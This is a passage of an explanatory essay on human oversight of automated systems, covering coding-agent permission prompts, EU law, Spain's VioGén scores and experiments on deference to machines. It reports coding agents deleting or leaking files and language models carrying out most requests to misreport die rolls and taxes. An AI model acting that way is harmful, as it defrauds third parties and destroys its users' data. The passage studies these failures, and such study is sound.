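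The 66.8% leaves out actions that a firm rule had already settled, and those may have belonged to the most cautious people. If we count them, 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, so the gap remains. Yan at first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone. The results were similar without the late recruits. The study can't explain why people with rules approved more. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan did not test this, and participants in all three groups reported feeling well in control.

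Approval fatigue explains little here. The study took about 11 minutes, and people who answered 18 prompts approved no more of the overreaching actions than people who answered 10. The stakes were also low, and some of the overreaching actions looked helpful. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant ring the airport to confirm a flight. People may approve an unrequested action because it seems like a good idea, as well as because they are tired of prompts.

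When the classifier in Claude Code's new default blocks an action, the agent either looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual approval. In the example of 1,000 requests, about 9 of the 13 blocked actions would be harmful, so a user would get few questions, most of them serious. Most of the questions in Yan's second group were serious too. Seven of the 10 concerned an overreach, and people still approved nearly half of those. Filtering out harmless requests doesn't by itself make people refuse the others, though a prompt that explained why the classifier had objected might put users more on guard, especially about something worse than travel insurance.

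### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. One interviewee who read each request called it exhausting. A third of those surveyed said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

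In something like triage, 76.6% also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This would be a sensible way to use limited attention, since reading a file rarely destroys it. But it only works if people notice what kind of request they have been given, and someone who has stopped reading won't. Most of Anthropic's testers clicked "approve" on commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

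In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that developers who review their agents' code carefully are also more careful about approving their agents' actions. Of the 203 developers they asked, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code is also no substitute for reviewing actions, because an action such as deleting a file elsewhere on the computer may leave no trace in the code.

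Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who review their agents' actions less closely may see more go wrong, so the difference doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

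These are self-reports, and neither survey drew a representative sample. The best source on damage outside the laboratory is a study by Zhong and colleagues of 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that corrupted, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. They judged that the user's role in approving actions contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had told the user too little to make an informed choice (a few cases involved both). People don't file bug reports when a prompt leads them to refuse an action, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often approval works. The figures do suggest that many users made the important decision earlier, when they switched the prompts off.

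### Negligence or a change of method?

Many users switch off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People do this more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported an earlier Anthropic analysis, from February 2026. In it, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and after roughly 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and the rate rose from about 5% to 9%.

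Anthropic interpreted this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when it goes wrong. In the terms of the first section, they would be moving from being in the loop to being on it. This may be a better use of their attention, because someone who follows the work can see where it is heading, which a prompt to approve one command doesn't show. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect their agents, so this kind of supervision does happen.

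But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer correct the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead, so some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks. The Decoder played down the increase in its subheading, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

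Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who give their agents more autonomy compensate by taking more care elsewhere, and found none. These developers tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive, and they used no more safeguards than others did. The comparison covers approvals and safeguards but not how closely people watch the agent at work, so it doesn't settle whether experienced users are replacing one form of care with another.

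In the same survey, 65% of developers said they interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they interrupt because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers are mostly steering the work, and the change of method makes sense for that. If an agent picks a clumsy design, they lose little by stopping it a few minutes later and having it start again.

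An interruption can prevent an irreversible action only if it comes before the action finishes, and the action may take a second or less. The user would have to be watching at that moment and understand the command at once. Answering an approval prompt is easier because the agent pauses until she responds. Automatic approval with occasional interruptions is therefore reasonable when the user has backups and the agent can't reach anything important, but close to negligent when neither is true.

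Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the live systems a business runs on. But people may not review closely even when the stakes are high. Wu and colleagues' respondents included 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving requests without close review more often than the other developers did.

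## What happens when officials and judges decide with an algorithm's advice?

While a developer who approves a bad command mostly risks her own project, an official who accepts a bad score from an algorithm risks harming someone else, such as a woman who has asked the police for protection or a defendant waiting for trial. Lawmakers usually address this risk by requiring a person to make the final decision, assuming that person will catch the algorithm's mistakes.

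Two EU laws rely on this assumption. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions such as when the person consents. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide asylum claims or criminal cases. Its Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable the overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act names. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

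The high-risk duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Can a law require awareness?

The EU's AI Act names only one cognitive bias, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) found no earlier EU law that names any cognitive bias. They also found nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names this one and leaves out others, such as algorithm aversion.

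Awareness is a state of mind, so somebody would have to prove that an overseer lacked it. Criminal courts similarly decide whether a defendant acted with intent. But if a manager accepts an AI's shortlist that leaves out a strong candidate, that decision alone can't show whether she deferred to the AI or read the application and agreed. Psychologists establish a bias from many decisions, usually in an experiment, and restaging an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could check the time stamps for signs that the manager wasn't paying attention.

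The expert would also need to know what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider treats its hiring system as fair if it selects every group at a rate at least 80% of the most successful group's. The system picks 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the list fails the test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. If the overseer approves the list, she may have trusted the system too much or made a reasonable legal judgement.

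Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider can't comply with Article 14 just by putting a warning in the manual, because the article requires oversight to be effective. If automation bias occurs anyway, they argue, it could count as evidence that the provider failed to comply. This makes the duty stricter and harder to meet, because warnings do little to prevent automation bias. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The developers in the previous section who knew of incidents with AI agents weren't more careful either.

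The Act also gives part of the responsibility for automation bias to the wrong party. It mentions the bias only among the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training and whether anyone answers for mistakes, all of which also affect the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could extend the duty to deployers through Article 26. They also want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. But they warn that a provider that fears a fine might design its system to make overseers doubt good advice, which could also harm the people whose cases the overseers decide.

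A provider can also avoid these duties by judging for itself that a system on the Act's list poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review", so a provider can cite human review as a reason that the rules on human reviewers don't apply to it.

In its SCHUFA judgment on the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that a lender used to decide on a loan. The court held that the score can count as an automated decision if the lender's decision rests decisively on it, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. This test is closer to how people actually decide, because it depends on the score's influence and not on who signed. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. But the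 court's test has the same problem of proof, as they consider it almost impossible for an outsider to show that a person really made a decision.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green thinks the problem is more fundamental than the wording. He examined 41 documents on how governments should use algorithms, including 23 passed or proposed laws. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

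Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An agency can satisfy them by having someone rubber-stamp the output, and in high-stakes areas such as criminal justice, a person usually makes the final decision already. Other policies require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm. Green accepts that officials often have this freedom, but argues that they overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases because people are bad at judging which advice is good.

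The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. None defines "meaningful", and Green doubts that these conditions help. In the experiments he cites, explanations led people to trust wrong advice more, and showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. Even people who don't simply defer to an algorithm give more weight to whatever it measures. Judges, law students and members of the public who saw risk scores in simulated cases paid more attention to risk and less to other considerations.

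He also argues that the requirement does harm by making bad systems acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants for risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors, bias and due process, but allowed judges to use the scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, and the court's worries remain if they do.

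The contradiction is weaker than he suggests, because a court can hold that a score may decide a close case and also that it didn't decide this one. But his broader point stands. The court had doubts about the tool and responded by relying on judges to correct it, without evidence that they can.

In another example, Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer jobseekers. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but told critics it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Green objects that making both claims lets an agency take credit when the system works and blame the caseworker when it doesn't. Researchers call a person who takes the blame for a system in this way a "moral crumple zone".

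His evidence supports the weak claim from the first section better than the strong one. It shows that people are unreliable overseers, but not that they catch nothing. He mentions an evaluation of a screening tool that helps child services workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Staff there overrode many of the tool's errors. To show that oversight does net harm, he would also need to show how often governments adopt systems they would have rejected without oversight. *Loomis* and the Austrian service are good illustrations, but they don't show how often this happens.

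Part of Green's objection doesn't depend on psychology. Even if an overseer corrected every mistaken match by a police facial recognition system, critics would still object to the surveillance. Green thinks good oversight would make such a system harder to oppose. He may be right, but this argument is about which systems a government should use, and better oversight wouldn't settle that question.

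Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in a written report and show evidence that any human overseers can do what it expects of them. The public would then review the report, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval. This also relies on people, including officials who want the system and citizens who may not read a long document. But they would judge the system once, using test results, before anyone depends on it, whereas a caseworker judges hundreds of outputs between other tasks.

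Green doesn't want to remove the overseers either, and he thinks research could improve their work. Like Laux and Ruschemeier, he wants evidence that people can oversee a particular system. Laux and Ruschemeier say testing every oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers to find it too expensive.

### Spain's VioGén scores

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. It covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a form with 35 questions about matters such as the violence, weapons and whether she is leaving the relationship. The system weighs the answers and rates her risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme, and this rating helps decide how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain,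 the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes occasional discreet checks at the lowest levels and an alarm button at the highest.

Officers can raise the level by hand if they think the danger is greater. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, at one point reports this as 95% of officers, but the original figure would fit a police force in which every officer changes 1 score in 20. The figure is also more than a decade old, and the ministry has since revised the questionnaire. Like the 97% approval rate for coding agents, it doesn't show whether people stepped in where it mattered.

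The numbers on killings are also easy to misread. In a sample of 98 domestic homicides from 2010 to 2022, VioGén had put 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. The scores could still be informative, because a large group at low risk can contain more deaths than a small group at high risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90,000 women get one of the two lowest scores and 9 of them are killed, while 10,000 get a higher score and 7 are killed. More than half of the deaths are then in the low-score group, even though a woman with a higher score is seven times as likely to be killed. In addition, the version of VioGén described in *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) predicted repeat violence of any severity and wasn't designed to predict killings.

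Some evidence favours VioGén. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the system has reduced repeat attacks overall, although its main case is Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her seven weeks after the police accepted a low score. The published research is also fairly positive, but The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes the criticism that the evaluations were done by researchers who work on the tool with the government. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the ministry's head of research says that further violence becomes much less likely once a woman has reported a man and is under police protection. This supports protecting women, but it doesn't show that the scores direct protection to the women who most need it.

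Outsiders can't easily check, because the ministry has rarely given academics access to the data. The ministry dismisses the Eticas audit, which relied on interviews and public records, because it didn't use VioGén's data. But the ministry had not taken up Eticas' offer of a free internal audit. A 2015 Spanish law requires controls such as audits for automated decisions by public bodies, but only when no human is involved. VioGén falls outside that law because an officer confirms each score. Green describes this kind of loophole, in which a system is exempt from scrutiny because a person is involved, even if that person rarely changes the result.

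The AI Act may or may not close this gap. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) classifies VioGén as probably high-risk, because police use it to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. But the Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that SCHUFA's scoring does, and the Eticas audit describes VioGén as a fairly simple statistical system that gives different weights to answers on a form.

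### A failure with several causes

In January 2025, a woman named Lina went to the police in Benalmádena, Spain. She said her ex-partner had been threatening her at home, and that day he had allegedly raised his hand as if to hit her. VioGén rated her risk as medium. A specialist court in Málaga refused her request for a restraining order that would have kept him away from her home. Her cousin says she wanted to change the locks. About three weeks after she went to the police, her ex-partner allegedly let himself in with his key, and a fire broke out. Lina died, and her mother and children escaped. The police arrested him.

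Automation bias may have played a part if an officer accepted the medium score without much thought, but the BBC's account doesn't show whether anyone considered raising the score. The head of Málaga's family violence police unit, who wasn't in charge of the case, accepted that something had gone wrong with the assessment, but said the only guilty party was the person who killed Lina.

The rules for each risk level also mattered. At medium risk, an officer had to follow up within 30 days, and Lina died before then. At high risk, the deadline would have been a week. Somebody chose those deadlines, presumably because there aren't enough officers to see every woman within a week. Even an officer who thought carefully about every score would have had to work with those deadlines.

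The court's refusal was a separate decision, and the score may or may not have influenced it. Another judge in Málaga told the BBC that she treats VioGén as one element among several. She sometimes grants orders to women VioGén rates at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger when the score is medium or high. If the judge who refused Lina's request works the same way, deference to an algorithm doesn't explain the refusal.

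So the outcome might have changed at four points or more: the formula, the officer's acceptance of the score, the follow-up rules and the court. Only the officer's acceptance clearly involves automation bias, and even there the effects of psychology and workload are hard to separate. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers become less willing to question the score as their workload grows. Training officers to be more sceptical could help, but only if the police can protect the additional women they identify.

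### Officials who overrule, and officials who don't

American judges who get a risk score before trial often don't follow it. Green cites several studies, including one by Stevenson and Doleac (2021), in which judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. He also cites work by Albright (2019) and others which found that judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Where this happened, introducing the tool widened racial gaps in detention.

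Green calls these overrides detrimental, but that is hard to establish in any single case because nobody can know what a detained person would have done if released. Judges also have to weigh things the score omits, as Green points out, so some overrides will be justified. The racial pattern is harder to defend, because relevant facts missing from the score could justify it only if they repeatedly counted against Black defendants.

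Police have made the opposite mistake. Officers in London who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

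But the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, an officer has to reject 24 matches out of 25, and a department with hundreds of officers using the system should expect some of them to accept a false match. Green holds the chief and the companies that sold the system more responsible than the officers, and the error rate supports his view.

Judges overrule an algorithm where police accept one, possibly because officials lean towards the mistake that will hurt them least. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while few people hear about a defendant jailed needlessly. An officer who raises a VioGén score immediately takes up colleagues' time, and one who leaves it alone usually sees nothing go wrong. This is a conjecture, but it fits both patterns better than a general tendency to trust or distrust machines.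 It also suggests that the same official might defer to one tool and resist another.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

Military crews have also erred both by relying on automated systems and by rejecting them. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved routinely relied on the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

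Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied such decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile, with up to 10 seconds for each. The features they had to judge by were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, after giving an answer, participants received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

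People who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after receiving its advice. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The researchers had predicted this pattern. They think people with no knowledge of AI are wary of it, people with a little are overconfident in it, and people with a lot know its limits.

These rates measure how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to. Half the advice was correct, and people were right to follow it in those cases. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgment. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and nothing hidden, participants averaged 53% correct, while guessing would give 50%. A person who is close to guessing loses little by taking advice, so the experiment is better evidence of who listens to an AI than of who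 relies on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age who had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice themselves. After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and views of AI, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of the rounds with wrong advice, compared with 18% for the civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to be extensively tested and trained as when it was said to be still in development. The description made little difference to the civilians.

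The researchers think military education may explain this, but admit they can't prove it. The cadets got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, and a practice score may not capture everything that made them better at the task. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI. Still, the result suggests that people don't all defer to machines to the same degree.

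Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, should produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice of any kind, and their table has 1,592.

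### Letting the algorithm decide

If a person adds little to a decision, a government could drop the person and let the algorithm decide alone. Green thinks this is sometimes right. His test depends on whether the decision needs discretion, meaning judgement about an individual's circumstances, and on whether the algorithm has passed rigorous and open evaluation:

| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
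|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

A good algorithm may do better without an official who can change its result when the decision follows fixed rules, such as whether an applicant's income is below a limit. Sentencing is different because it needs discretion and because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, no standard outside the legal process can establish whether a court's decision was correct. A developer can test whether a tool predicts new arrests, but not whether it gives the right sentence.

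Citizens may also object to an algorithm even if it decides accurately. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Protesters against such systems have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". A government might therefore keep a human decision-maker because people want one, even if she doesn't make the decisions more accurate. That is reasonable if she considers each case. If she only signs what the algorithm produces, people accept the decision because they wrongly believe she considered it.

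Letting people appeal to a human afterwards would be more honest, and the reviewer would see fewer cases and could spend longer on each. But the person the algorithm had wronged would have to know about the right to appeal and have the means to use it. Appeals can also be slow, and a family that has lost its benefits may not be able to wait.

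## How do people behave when they hand authority to a machine or take orders from one?

The officials in the previous section received advice and then decided for themselves, whereas someone who delegates to an AI system sets a goal and lets the system choose how to reach it. A landlord who would never call his competitors to agree on rents might still buy pricing software and set it to earn as much as possible. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rental pricing algorithm that engaged in unlawful price fixing. Human oversight relies on people treating the decisions they delegate as their own, so how responsible the landlord feels matters for safety.

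### Cheating without asking for it

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments on delegation and honesty. In the first, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, and they instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote explicit rules, stating what the program should report for each number on the die. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one inflated some of the rolls, and one contained only sixes. The rest set a goal on a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second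 experiment, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could also choose to report the rolls themselves. The share of honest people was about the same both times:

| Who reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program given explicit rules | 75% |
| A program given examples | 50% |
| A program given a general goal | 15% |

The researchers explain this by saying that most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, or being seen that way, and will give up some money to avoid it. Someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6" has spelled out a lie, whereas turning a dial to "maximize profit" only sets an ordinary business goal, which the program then meets by reporting false numbers. A vague instruction therefore lets a person profit from cheating without asking for it.

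The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only people who turned the dial all the way to accuracy counted as honest, and the other six positions counted as partial or full cheating. If people had set the dial at random, one in seven, or 14%, would have counted as honest. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers, so people did ask for inflated reports. But a person who left the dial near the middle without much thought would also have inflated the reports.

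Other results fit the explanation less well. Writing out dishonest rules should feel about as bad as lying in person, yet honesty fell from 95% in person to 75% with written rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. They had also predicted that more people would delegate when they could give vague instructions, but about half delegated regardless of how they had to give them. People apparently used the cover that vague instructions gave them but didn't delegate in order to get it.

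### Asking a person and asking a machine

These two experiments can't show that the machine caused the cheating, because neither had participants set a dial for a human assistant. Later experiments compared the two directly. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a chatbot and once for a person. Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, with no clear difference between instructions for the chatbot and for the person.

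They then tried a task closer to real life, in which 695 people earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. That difference could matter to a tax office with millions of taxpayers, but it is far smaller than the effect of the dial.

So vagueness seems to matter more than the machine, and people used other people as cover long before chatbots. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who could choose an agent to share money for them tended to choose the ones who would give away the least. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it summarises Köbis and colleagues as showing that delegation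 "will increase the likelihood of dishonest behaviour".

Delegation can even make people behave better. In the collective risk dilemma, group members risk losing their money unless they put enough of it into a common fund. Delegating to artificial agents increased cooperation in this game, possibly because people who must fix their contributions in advance can't back out when others give less. In the die-roll task, by contrast, a commitment made in advance helps only the person who made it.

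### When the subordinate refuses

A manager who wants something dishonest done also needs someone willing to do it. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and paid them 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, but many still refused to cheat. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task.

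At these rates, if 100 managers each asked for full cheating, 25 to 40 would get it from human employees, compared with 60 to 95 if they asked models instead. Replacing employees with models would therefore increase cheating even if managers were no more dishonest than before. A company that does this may not notice that it has removed a safeguard, because nobody designed employees' reluctance to be one.

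The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity, meant to make the models refuse, worked on GPT-4, but the other three still mostly cheated. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked on all four. A user who wants to cheat won't add that ban, and a developer can't write a separate one for every kind of fraud.

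### Following a robot through smoke

A person who takes directions from a machine may not have chosen its goal. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had volunteers follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room without telling them what the study was about. While they were there, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in through.

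All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it make mistakes on the way to the room a few minutes earlier. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*) that the team had expected some people to trust the robot, but "we didn't expect 100 percent of people would". Algorithm aversion should have led those who saw the mistakes to go their own way. Perhaps people had no time in the smoke to weigh the robot's record, or they thought a robot could get lost on the way to a meeting and still know where the fire exits were.

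The setting was unusually realistic for a laboratory study, but following the robot was not clearly a mistake. A back exit also leads outside, and whoever put an emergency robot in the building presumably had a reason. The researchers also had the robot point to a dark room with no visible exit. The news service Science in Poland later reported that most people followed it, but the paper claims only that most didn't leave the way they had come in, which would also be true of anyone who stayed where they were.

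### Changing one's mind about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested deference on a task in which following the machine did make people perform worse. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

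The robot disagreed with them in half the rounds, at random. When it did, 135 students changed their answers 58% of the time, and 423 people recruited online did so 67% of the time. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%. (The 41% looks too low. If the online group started out as accurate in these rounds as in the others, at least 45% of their final answers should have been right, given how often they changed them.) When the robot agreed with people, they nearly always kept their answers, so the loss over all 12 rounds was about half as large.

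The participants knew nobody would die, but the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Most said they took the task seriously. They were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. The robot had told them it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so it's hard to call all of this deference foolish. Each image appeared for 0.65 seconds, people were unsure of their first answers, and the robot said it was programmed to process such images. But participants could have noticed that the robot disagreed suspiciously often. If two people answer yes-or-no questions independently and agree only half the time, at least one of them is doing no better than guessing. Still, 12 rounds are few, and the participant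 might have been the one guessing.

The experiment also used a task that a machine ought to be good at, and it tested no soldiers. The West Point cadets in the previous section followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, so training may help, although that study used a different task.

People who thought the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, so Holbrook and colleagues conclude that they trusted its competence rather than simply deferring to its authority. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people had to pick out a terrorist from a group of suspects. Almost nobody chose one particular suspect until the researchers said an AI had identified him, and then 35% did. Asked why, they wrote that they trusted the AI and that it doesn't make mistakes.

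### When the machine gives the order

Obedience in the strict sense means doing something because an authority demands it, even if it seems wrong. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks to someone in another room. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated a milder version, in which the supposed shocks stopped at 150 volts. A professor gave the orders to 20 people and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20.

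In each group of 20, 18 people pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland reports that, as far as the researchers know, this is the first evidence that people will harm someone because a robot tells them to. Groups this small can't show that the robot had as much authority as the professor, because they could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. The robot also followed the researchers' script in their own laboratory, so a participant could reasonably have thought that the university was giving the orders and the robot was only passing them on. An AI agent that a company puts in charge of its staff would have similar backing, so the result may still apply to workplaces.

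When the task was dull instead of cruel, people obeyed the robot less than they obeyed a human. SWPS University, where the researchers work, describes a later experiment in which people had to change the extensions of computer files while a robot or a human supervised them and urged them on if they stopped. The rate of obedience was 63% with the robot and 75% with the human. On average, people changed 224 files with the robot and 355 with the human.

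Older studies disagree in similar ways. According to *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), people protested more when a robot made them do a tedious task than when a human did. In one experiment, people complied more with a robot that seemed to have authority over the experimenter, but in another they complied more with a robot that had no authority. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports that a group of robots swayed people's answers in one experiment but not in another, and that children conformed where adults tended to resist.

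People also care about how the machine behaves. In a drone training scenario described in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, participants were less willing to accept advice from an AI that disregarded ethical principles. That reluctance may protect people from a system that openly proposes something cruel, but it wouldn't have helped Holbrook's participants, whose robot gave bad advice that looked like good advice.

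### The person nearest the machine

After an accident, investigators and reporters want to know who was in charge, and the person closest to the machine is the easiest to find. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person, who may have had little control over the machine, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this person takes the blame and so protects the system and the people who built it.

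One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot couldn't work without them, and the plane switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevent dangerous manoeuvres. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, the pilots had to point the nose down.

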